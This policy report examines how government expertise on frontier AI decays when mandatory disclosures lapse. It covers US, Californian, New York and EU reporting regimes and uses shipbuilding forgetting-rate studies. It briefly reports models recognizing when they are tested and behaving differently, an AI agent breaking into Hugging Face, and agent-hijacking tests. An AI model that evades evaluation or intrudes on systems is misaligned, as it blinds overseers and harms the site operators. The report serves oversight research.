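# How government expertise on frontier AI erodes when required disclosures lapse

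## What does a government need to know about frontier AI, and how does it find out?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks with little help. Governments want to understand these models because an ability that helps a chemist or a network engineer may also help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid. But the company that made a new model holds most of the information about it, so since 2023 several governments have required developers to report certain facts and have set up small offices whose staff can read the reports and run their own tests. These requirements can lapse if they expire, lose funding, are revoked by a new administration or are no longer enforced. A lapse cuts off information, but it is harder to tell whether it also erodes the expertise of the people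 who used to receive it.

### Models, agencies and tests

No fixed technical threshold defines a frontier model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, uses a common definition, under which such models "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The frontier therefore moves, and knowledge of last year's models goes out of date. Lawmakers have tried to define it by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and the US executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Caputo objects that developers increasingly improve their models by means other than a bigger initial training run, so the count becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International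 AI Safety Report 2026*, also find that recent gains come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training. If the count is unreliable, government needs people who can assess the models themselves.

Three public bodies do most of that judging in the West. In the United States, the Commerce Department founded the US AI Safety Institute within days of the 2023 order, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Below, CAISI refers to the office under all three names. The list of duties on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for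 Super Intelligence (CAISI)* page repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", and neither version includes a power to demand information from a company.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the government's science and technology department. It tests frontier models, and it too depends on the voluntary cooperation of developers, several of whom promised the British government early access in 2023. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a stronger legal basis. The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, and the Office organized the drafting of a Code of Practice that sets out how they can comply.

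These bodies mostly run, or want to run, evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluation before release is called pre-deployment testing. Some evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which testers score every model the same way. Others use red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and look for ways to make the model misbehave. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

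The DualChem benchmark gives an idea of the work involved in testing frontier models. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, developed it with CAISI and released it in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale tried the benchmark on roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly. The best models answered about two thirds correctly. Models also answered most of the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous. Scale kept the questions secret because models "overfit" to widely circulated tests, meaning that they do better on the test without getting better at chemistry.

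So even a good test becomes less useful over time. Bengio and colleagues give further reasons for this. Top models eventually score so close to the maximum on a benchmark that it no longer distinguishes them, and models have become more likely to recognize when they are being tested and to behave differently. They also caution that a red team's failure to find a danger is weak evidence that the danger is small. An agency cannot expect a set of evaluations to still work after three years without updates.

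### The four parts of technical capacity

An agency has technical capacity when it can understand a technology without relying on the manufacturer's word. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) call nearly the same thing technical competence, the "ability to understand, analyze, and draw conclusions from the information reported". They distinguish it from the ability to guard secrets, the legal authority and resources to act, and independence. The distinction matters because an office can lose either its legal authority or its expert staff without losing the other.

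Capacity has four parts: people, tools, access and routines. CAISI has examples of each, most of them described in slides that NIST (2026) prepared in March 2026. Its people are its own staff and specialists in cyber, chemical and biological risks from across the government. Its tools include a replica of an office software suite, filled with thousands of realistic files, which CAISI used to test whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent working there. Another tool automatically searches for attacks and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. For access, CAISI had memoranda with three frontier developers as of March 2026. These let it examine models before and after release, and waived the terms of service that would otherwise forbid staff to attack them. Its routines include draft guidelines on how to run evaluations that others can reproduce.

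The four parts depend on one another. A replica office suite soon stops resembling a real office if no engineer maintains it, and an invitation to test a model next week is of little use to an agency with nobody free to test it. Disclosure directly supports only access, if access includes information about models as well as the models themselves. A lapse therefore erodes expertise only if the damage spreads from missing information to stale tools, abandoned routines and departing staff, which is plausible but needs evidence.

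### What outsiders cannot see

To test a car's safety, the US road safety agency puts dummies in it, drives it into a wall, analyzes the data and publishes the result. The agency needs only the car to do this, but much of what bears on an AI model's safety is not in the finished product.

Kolt and colleagues propose that developers tell governments about the model design, computing power, choice and filtering of data, and rewarded behavior in current and upcoming training runs. They would restrict this information to government because competitors could exploit it. It is useful to officials largely because it comes early. A government that hears of a run while it is under way can prepare for the model before anyone has it.

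A government also needs developers' internal test results. A developer can test a model with its safeguards off, so it can tell whether a model that declines to explain how to disable a power station is unable to explain it or is only refusing. A customer cannot tell, because they see only the finished model with its safeguards in place. Developers also know about their own safety incidents, including near misses, in which something went wrong but caused no harm. Kolt and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents, one of which held more than 2,000 reports when they wrote, cover harms from released systems and leave out near misses.

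Models are hardest for outsiders to observe when the company that built them is using them internally, perhaps months before release or with no release planned. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that write research code, generate training data or maintain the systems on which their successors will run. It recommends that developers disclose how long these models operate without a human steering them, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A little of this information is already public. Anthropic, for instance, voluntarily reported that its staff had used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's development, and that the preview version had produced an average fourfold gain in productivity.

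*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies a circular problem in the law. Whether a rule covers a company often depends on how much computing power it used, what its models can do and how it uses them. Regulators need those facts to establish jurisdiction, but they cannot compel the company to disclose them until they have established it. A right to inspect code and model weights on request does not help officials who do not know there is anything to request.

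### Three routes and three directions

Governments learn about frontier models by three routes, and each brings in a different sort of knowledge.

Required disclosure is information that a law, rule or order obliges a company to give. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and revoked by President Trump in January 2025, required developers of the largest models to report their training activities and red-teaming results to the federal government. California now requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. Such duties reach companies that would rather stay silent, but they mainly provide documents, and the company runs the tests and writes the summaries. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* that the 2023 order did not encourage developers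 to share the models themselves before sale.

Voluntary agreements give the government access to frontier models. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 CAISI evaluations, some of unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), extended this approach with a framework under which developers may offer the government up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners receive a model. The order's terms cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory license, and a company can stop taking part if it finds the arrangement inconvenient.

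An agency can also test models that are already public. It can do so without the developer's help if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. But the agency gets the model no earlier than everyone else, and the downloaded file contains no information about near misses during training or what the company is now running internally.

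The argument depends on which of these routes builds expertise. If officials become expert mainly by working with models, losing a reporting duty might do them little harm as long as developers keep giving them access. If they become expert by receiving comparable facts from every developer, year after year, a few voluntary agreements seem a weak replacement.

Information also flows inward from companies to government, internally between parts of government, and outward from government to the public and the legislature. As part of the internal flow, CAISI chairs a task force called TRAINS, through which it shares findings with the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. One flow can stop while another continues. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported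 in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The public can learn a good deal about the outward flow from that report, but little about what CAISI's staff know.

Suppose a large California developer finishes training a model in January, and until May only the company's engineers use it, to write code for the next model. The company describes the risks of that use in its quarterly summary to the state. This required disclosure is an inward flow of information, though federal officials learn of it only if the state passes the summary on. In May the company lends CAISI a copy without safeguards, under a voluntary agreement. CAISI tests whether the model can help with cyberattacks and sends the results to colleagues at the National Security Agency, which is an internal flow. In June the company publishes the weights. CAISI downloads them, tests the model again without needing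 anyone's permission, and publishes an assessment that Congress and prospective buyers can read, which is an outward flow.

Without the reporting duty, the government would not know what happened between January and May unless the company chose to tell it. For this model, everything from May onwards would look unaffected. The dispute is over whether that would still be true by the tenth or twentieth model.

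### The claim and its rivals

The claim to test is that an agency's expertise decays when required disclosure stops, and that it is slow to restore. Decay and slow recovery need separate evidence. Kolt and colleagues offer suggestive support for slow recovery. They call the mix of competence, authority, security and independence a new "muscle" for governments, one that will take significant time and talent to grow. But their judgment is about building capacity for the first time. Rebuilding might go faster if former staff return and old methods survive on file, or slower if the technology has moved on in the meantime.

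Government expertise can also erode for reasons unrelated to disclosure. The most obvious is lack of money. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget according to the Associated Press, and an office of that size might struggle however many reports it received. Even a well-funded agency can lose specialists to AI companies that offer higher salaries. Politics may change an office's purpose or what its staff feel free to say. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had been asked to report informally to the White House, which worried critics but which others saw as a way to gain influence and funding. Skilled people also sometimes leave offices that lack a leader, and CAISI had no permanent director in November 2026.

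These causes are hard to separate from a lapse because they often accompany it. A government that withdraws a reporting duty may well also be changing the office that read the reports, and if staff leave in the same year, the timing alone cannot show which change made them leave. Researchers can learn more from agencies where only one thing changed, such as an office that lost its reports but kept its budget, or one that lost its experts while reports kept arriving.

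## Which disclosures about frontier AI have been required, and which have lapsed?

From January 2024 to January 2025, frontier AI developers in the United States had to report to the federal government about their largest models. Only one round of that reporting is on record. A voluntary scheme has operated in its place since the summer of 2026, while California, New York and the European Union have passed their own disclosure laws. By December 2026, a developer in San Francisco had to disclose more about its models to California and the European Union than to the federal government.

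### The federal duty: section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from accessing the dangerous abilities. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

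Nobody can measure a model's dangerous abilities before the model exists, so the order set provisional thresholds in computing power. The threshold for models was 10²⁶ operations in training, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast network links between the machines. A cluster at that threshold would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations at its peak speed, or about five weeks at a more realistic third of that speed. Officials could therefore expect to hear about the hardware before anyone had used it to train a reportable model.

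The Commerce Department restated the reporting items in a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs and how they protected those runs against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held each model's weights (its trained parameters), how they guarded those weights, and the results of red-team tests. Commerce was particularly interested in tests of whether a model could help non-state actors obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

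A president needs statutory authority for an order like this, and Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the president require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The Commerce Department argued that weapons makers would build frontier models into their products, so the government had to know who was making the models, how reliable and secure the models were, and what an adversary might do with them.

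Mehra (2025) objects in *Executive Orders on AI*, a Mercatus Center policy brief, that the Act exists to increase production and secure supplies of tangible goods, and that demands for test results have little connection to either. Mehra accepts that the Act's information-gathering clause was a plausible source for the duty but doubts that the order would have survived in court. The disagreement is over how much an industry study can cover. The text favors Commerce's reading, since the clause covers information as such, but the same argument would justify questioning almost any industry whose products the military might buy.

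The reporting duty was also fragile because it rested on the Defense Production Act, which can expire. Mehra recalls that Congress let the Act lapse in 1990, and that President George H. W. Bush had to reproduce some of its provisions by executive order for the duration of the Gulf War. Such a duty can end because a president revokes the order that imposed it or because Congress fails to renew the Act.

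### What companies reported in 2024

In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce was already requiring companies to report on their most powerful models. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) concluded that the announcement referred to a mandatory survey that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had issued on January 26. BIS mainly administers export controls, but it also has a long-standing program of surveying defense suppliers. It sent the AI survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models.

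Some companies answered the survey, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later wrote of "companies that completed the survey". Neither the proposed rule nor the accompanying announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), gives the number of respondents, their names or anything they reported. The announcement calls the survey a pilot. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defense, so the omission is not suspicious, but without these details outsiders cannot judge how much BIS learned.

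In September 2024 BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the training threshold. If that was right, much of what companies could report in 2024 concerned plans, hardware and security, which suggests that their answers contained fewer test results than the order's drafters wanted.

The companies' answers went to BIS, while the evaluators who tested models worked at NIST's AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), in a different part of the same department. The order linked the two by having companies follow NIST's guidance on red-teaming once NIST had written it. But the proposed rule gives the institute no role in reading the reports, and the public record does not show whether its staff ever saw them. If they did not, the end of the reporting requirement did not directly deprive the government's most skilled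 AI evaluators of any information.

### The quarterly reports that never began

Commerce announced its proposed rule on September 9, 2024, and took comments until October 11. The rule would have turned the one-time survey into quarterly reporting. Each quarter, every covered company would have emailed BIS to say whether it planned, within six months, to train a model above 10²⁶ operations or acquire a cluster above the reporting threshold. BIS would then have sent detailed questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete a partial response, and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

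BIS estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year responding, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, which is roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. This is a small burden for firms that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, but the estimate leaves out the risk of a leak. BIS acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to store it.

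The proposal already addressed part of Caputo's objection to computing thresholds, because it defined training to include fine-tuning, the later stage in which a developer adjusts a model's behavior. The biological models with the lower threshold were to have a separate survey.

Quarterly reporting would have given BIS staff practice in writing technical questions, recognizing evasive answers and comparing tests across all large developers. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, the Biden administration left office without publishing a final rule, so this practice never started.

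### What the revocation ended

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that this immediately halted the reporting requirements. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. The new order told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, and to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

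The replacement order does not mention the BIS survey, the companies' answers or the proposed rule. The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) described the revocation's full effect as still under assessment. The record does not show whether BIS kept the 2024 answers, whether anyone still consults them, or what became of the officials who wrote the survey. The answers presumably stayed confidential, because that protection came from the Defense Production Act, not the revoked order.

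The January 2025 revocation ended the instruction to collect information from AI developers, and the government lost that information as a result, but it seems to have left much of the legal power to collect it in place. BIS drew its authority from the Act through a 2012 executive order, under which it also surveys other industries. In principle, it could question AI developers again without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

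This makes the American lapse a weak test of how fast expertise decays. BIS had processed only one pilot survey, so it had few established practices to lose. It mostly lost capacity that it might have developed by 2026, which is harder to measure than the loss of existing capacity.

### The voluntary replacement: Executive Order 14409

Federal interest in early information about new models returned in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown software flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The Washington think tank CSIS recounts what followed in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system modeled on drug approval. The White House scheduled a milder order for signing on May 21 but withdrew it at the last minute after technology executives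 objected. The order Trump signed on June 2 gave the government up to 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in a leaked draft.

According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, former White House AI adviser David Sacks secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, an economic official, also pushed for the clause on mandatory licensing. The clause gives no authority for such licensing, but it does not prohibit it under another law or mention reporting duties.

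The order gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, the leading technical role. The NSA was to work with the Treasury and CISA, the federal cyber defense agency, to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", according to the text in the Federal Register. The director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a consulting role.

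The framework can give officials access to the model itself, but it does not restore the right they had under section 4.2 to be told about planned training runs, custody of weights and new clusters. The new benchmark covers only cyber abilities, while the earlier reporting duty also covered biological weapons and self-replication. The order therefore supports expertise in cyber abilities alone, at agencies that publish little.

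Both the benchmarking process and the access framework were due within 60 days, by August 1, 2026. On August 3 a White House official told Axios that the framework had been complete by the deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), but only the White House's word supports this. The official's statement did not cover the benchmarking process, which is not known to have met the deadline.

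Nobody outside the process can check this because the White House decided not to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the decision the next day. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers.

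The White House let participating companies read the final text at a meeting in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that they were working largely from memory. One person familiar with the process summarized the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The NSA had either not yet settled its classified threshold or not shared it widely.

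Observers disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. CSIS expected the order to change little because five major developers had already signed testing agreements with CAISI. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. If companies feel they cannot refuse, officials may see nearly every important model, much as they would under a legal duty. But unwritten pressure can change with the people who apply it, and because the framework is unpublished, Congress has no way to notice if companies quietly stop cooperating.

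The Axios *Scoop* found that the framework also has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their models cause before release. Sources raised this after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The 2024 duty had the same gap. Congress has not passed a law defining an AI incident or establishing who should investigate one.

In place of a law, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on September 29, 2026. As Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. In early December the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire the auditor by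 December 31, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

These audits could produce much of the knowledge that section 4.2 was meant to obtain, but the promised reports go to the companies' own boards. Federal engineers will see them only if a company chooses to share them. That could change, since the accord suggests that writing the steps into law may make sense "over time".

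### What California, New York and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must report on their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send confidential quarterly summaries about internal use of their models to the California Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes.

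Developers must also report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53's definition of a critical incident mostly requires physical injury or a catastrophic harm, which probably explains why Axios's sources thought state laws did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

SB 53 is the closest American successor to section 4.2, and it sends companies' disclosures to an agency that specializes in emergencies. The statute does not require the people who read them to be able to evaluate a model. The agency may share incident reports with the federal government but is not required to, so CAISI's evaluators are not guaranteed to see them. From 2027 the agency must publish an anonymized annual summary, from which outsiders will learn something about the number and kind of incidents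 but little about any one model.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will make it the second state to receive such disclosures. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The reports will go to a new oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services. The office will have to hire or borrow AI expertise, because the department's experience is in supervising banks and insurers.

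The European Union routes companies' reports to technical staff most directly. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, the AI Act's computing threshold. It must also report serious incidents and keep technical documentation ready for the EU AI Office. Companies that signed the Code of Practice also send the Office reports on the risks of each covered model.

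The AI Office employs technical specialists, and the Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, so the same institution can read a company's account and test whether it is true. The Office's expertise depends more on how often it has used these powers since August 2026 than on having them, and three or four months is too short a time to judge.

### Federal attempts to override state law

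The state laws could lapse too, if Congress overrode them and set a weaker federal standard or none at all. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order intended to encourage AI development by "preempting or penalizing burdensome state regulation", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) put it. An executive order generally cannot preempt, or displace, state law on its own, so the order directed White House advisers to work with Congress on a uniform national framework. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the final order limited its call for legislation in ways that an earlier draft had not, after opposition that included Republican members of Congress.

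As part of this effort, the Justice Department had by June 2026 joined xAI's challenge to a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, a different subject from frontier disclosure, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would have created a federal framework and temporarily preempted certain state AI laws. The effect of preemption on government expertise would depend on what replaced the state duties. A federal standard that sent California's quarterly summaries to CAISI would give them more capable readers than they have now, but a moratorium on state laws without a federal duty would repeat the lapse of January 2025 at the state level.

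### Duties begun, lapsed and in force

| Duty or scheme | Key dates | Who receives the information | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 | Signed October 30, 2023; survey issued January 26, 2024 | Bureau of Industry and Security | Lapsed January 20, 2025 |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Proposed September 2024 | Bureau of Industry and Security | Never made final |
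| EU duties on general-purpose models | Applied from August 2, 2025; enforceable from August 2, 2026 | EU AI Office | In force |
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Office of Emergency Services; the public for plans and release reports | In force |
| Executive Order 14409 framework | Signed June 2, 2026; framework complete by August 1, according to the White House | NSA and other federal agencies | Voluntary and unpublished |
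| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026; first deadlines December 31, 2026 | Committees of the companies' own boards | Voluntary |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Starts January 1, 2027 |

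## How does an agency's expertise decay when information stops arriving?

When the US reporting duty lapsed in January 2025, the government lost information at once, but its officials did not immediately know less. Any loss of expertise had to come later, through changes in what those officials did, learned and could still use. Economists and political scientists have studied how expertise decays, mostly in factories and in agencies that have nothing to do with AI. Some of the losses they describe would follow directly from a lapse. Others would occur even if every company kept reporting, and a lapse would matter to those only if it kept the agency from replacing what it had lost.

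### Learning depends on what an agency already knows

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define absorptive capacity as an organization's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, take it in and use it. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the organization already knows. In one psychology experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they already understood the concepts.

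Officials who read about AI training are in a similar position. An official might have last read a training report in 2024, when the size of the initial training run was still the usual guide to a model's ability. In 2026, a company reports that its new model used less computing power for initial training than the previous one, but far more reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers to hard tasks. This official might conclude that the company had built a smaller model, while one who had followed the field would suspect a large gain in ability and ask which tasks the company rewarded.

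Cohen and Levinthal call the extreme outcome "lockout". An organization that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again be able to use new information from it, however valuable. They give two reasons. An organization that knows little about a field overlooks signs that the field has become more important, so it sees no reason to invest again. Even if it does notice, catching up takes more investment than keeping up would have, because earlier learning makes later learning easier.

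The American case fits only part of this theory, which is about companies. The government did notice that the field had changed, and fifteen months after the revocation the White House again took up the idea of early access to new models. But it was responding to a company's public announcement about its own model, Mythos. Cohen and Levinthal expect this of organizations with modest absorptive capacity, which tend to react to failures instead of looking ahead. A government can also restart an office after a political alarm without expecting a profit, which weakens the first reason for lockout. The second reason remains, and money only partly removes it. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that hiring staff or consultants is enough to replace the missing capacity, because newcomers need time to learn an organization's particular needs and procedures.

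Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside knowledge, complicates the claim that losing disclosures erodes expertise. They report that companies that do their own research are better at using other people's, and that brief exposure to information teaches little without sustained effort. An agency's nearest equivalent to research is running its own evaluations. By that logic, BIS gained little absorptive capacity from one round of survey answers, while CAISI would keep most of its capacity for as long as it kept testing models. Cohen and Levinthal also cite the psychologist Harry Harlow, who found that if a learner stops practicing a type of problem before mastering it, little of the learning carries over to the next type. BIS seems to have stopped too soon in this sense, after its 2024 pilot survey.

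Reports can still help evaluators decide how to test a model. If a developer reports that its red team got a model to write working attack code only after giving it a particular debugging tool, CAISI can give the model the same tool. Without the report, its staff might not include the tool in their tests and could miss the capability.

Absorptive capacity also has to extend beyond the testers. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", who follow outside developments and translate them for colleagues, and warn that relying on a few of them may not be enough, since the colleagues need relevant knowledge of their own. CAISI is the gatekeeper for the agencies in its TRAINS task force. If specialists at the Department of Energy no longer understand what a score on a cyber evaluation implies for a power grid, CAISI's findings will be of little use to them, however expert CAISI remains.

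### Forgetting without practice

Much of an evaluator's skill lies in elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. The evaluator chooses prompts, gives it suitable tools, notices when the model fails for a trivial reason, such as a missing software package, and runs the test again. Written notes capture some of this skill, but the rest is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down and which fades when they stop using it. People who study nuclear weapons worry about the same loss among designers who no longer test what they design.

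Economists measure this fading as knowledge depreciation. Let K be an organization's stock of know-how, d the share of it that disappears each month, and q the know-how that a month of practice adds. Next month's stock is then

(1 − d)K + q

With steady practice, know-how (K) settles at q/d, the level where the monthly loss, dK, equals the monthly gain, q. If practice stops altogether, the share left after n months is (1 − d)ⁿ. If an organization cuts its practice to a quarter, its know-how falls slowly toward a quarter of its former level. At a monthly loss of 4 percent, it would still have 71 percent of its former know-how after one year and 53 percent after two.

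The size of d matters a great deal, and the best-known estimates of it disagree. They come from studies of Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American shipyards built to a common design during the Second World War. Bongers (2017), in *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry*, recounts that the labor needed to build one fell by 55 percent between December 1941 and December 1944. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied 13 of the yards and concluded that only 3.2 percent of the know-how present at the start of a year would remain at its end. That implies a loss of about 25 percent a month, since 0.75 to the twelfth power is about 0.032.

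Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records in the National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships the yards were building. The resulting rates of forgetting were much lower than earlier estimates and "may well be zero". In a 2025 book, the physicist César Hidalgo puts Thompson's figure at 3 to 6 percent a month. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an online essay that quotes the book, repeats Hidalgo's conclusion that once a yard stopped building, it would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is roughly right at 6 percent a month, but at 3 percent the yard would still have 69 percent of its knowledge after a year.

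Aircraft production gives an estimate in the same range. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* studied the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours of direct labor, about a sixth of what the first had taken. The hours then rose again, which an ordinary learning curve cannot explain because it assumes that experience only accumulates. Benkard found that forgetting explained the data better than a 1977 strike or the effect of building several versions at once. Lockheed had kept about 96 percent of its experience from one month to the next, or 61 percent over a year. By Benkard's estimate of the learning rate, a plant with 61 percent of its former experience would need roughly 40 percent more labor to build the next plane.

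The table shows what each rate implies for an organization that stops practicing completely.

| Source of the estimate | Monthly loss | Left after one year | Left after two years | Time until half is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, 1990 estimate | 25% | 3% | 0.1% | 2.4 months |
| Liberty ships, re-estimate, high end | 6% | 48% | 23% | 11 months |
| L-1011 aircraft | 4% | 61% | 38% | 17 months |
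| Liberty ships, re-estimate, low end | 3% | 69% | 48% | 23 months |

Even the slower rates may be too high. *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting* attributes many large estimates to missing data. If a factory switches to a more complicated product while its output is falling, each unit takes longer to make, and an economist with no record of the switch will mistake the extra hours for forgetting. Thompson's much lower estimate, based on richer records of the same ships, suggests this happened in the most famous case. The 25 percent figure is therefore a poor basis for claims about how fast a government agency forgets.

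The lower figures do not transfer easily to AI evaluation either, because they measure extra labor hours. A shipyard builds nearly the same ship repeatedly, so if its workers lose skill, the extra hours show up in its payroll. An evaluation team examines a new model each time. If the team gets worse at eliciting a model's capabilities, it may finish in the usual time but report that the model cannot do something it can. Nobody would notice until someone else got a better performance from the model. Lost skill is therefore harder to detect in an evaluation agency than in a shipyard, and it makes models look safer than they are.

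The aircraft case probably exaggerates, in some respects, what an agency would lose. Lockheed's union contract let senior workers claim better jobs as they opened and take over junior workers' jobs in a layoff, so one vacancy could lead as many as ten people to change jobs. Evaluation offices have no such chain of moves. They can also save the code for their tests. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* found that suppliers' knowledge of how to achieve quality faded less when it was embodied in technology than when it lived in routines or people. CAISI's replica office suite is an example of know-how embodied in technology.

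Other features suggest faster decay. Benkard notes that aircraft workers repeat some tasks only rarely, which helps explain their high rate of forgetting. An agency that tests a few major models a year similarly has long gaps between related tasks. Small teams are also more vulnerable because one resignation can remove a whole skill.

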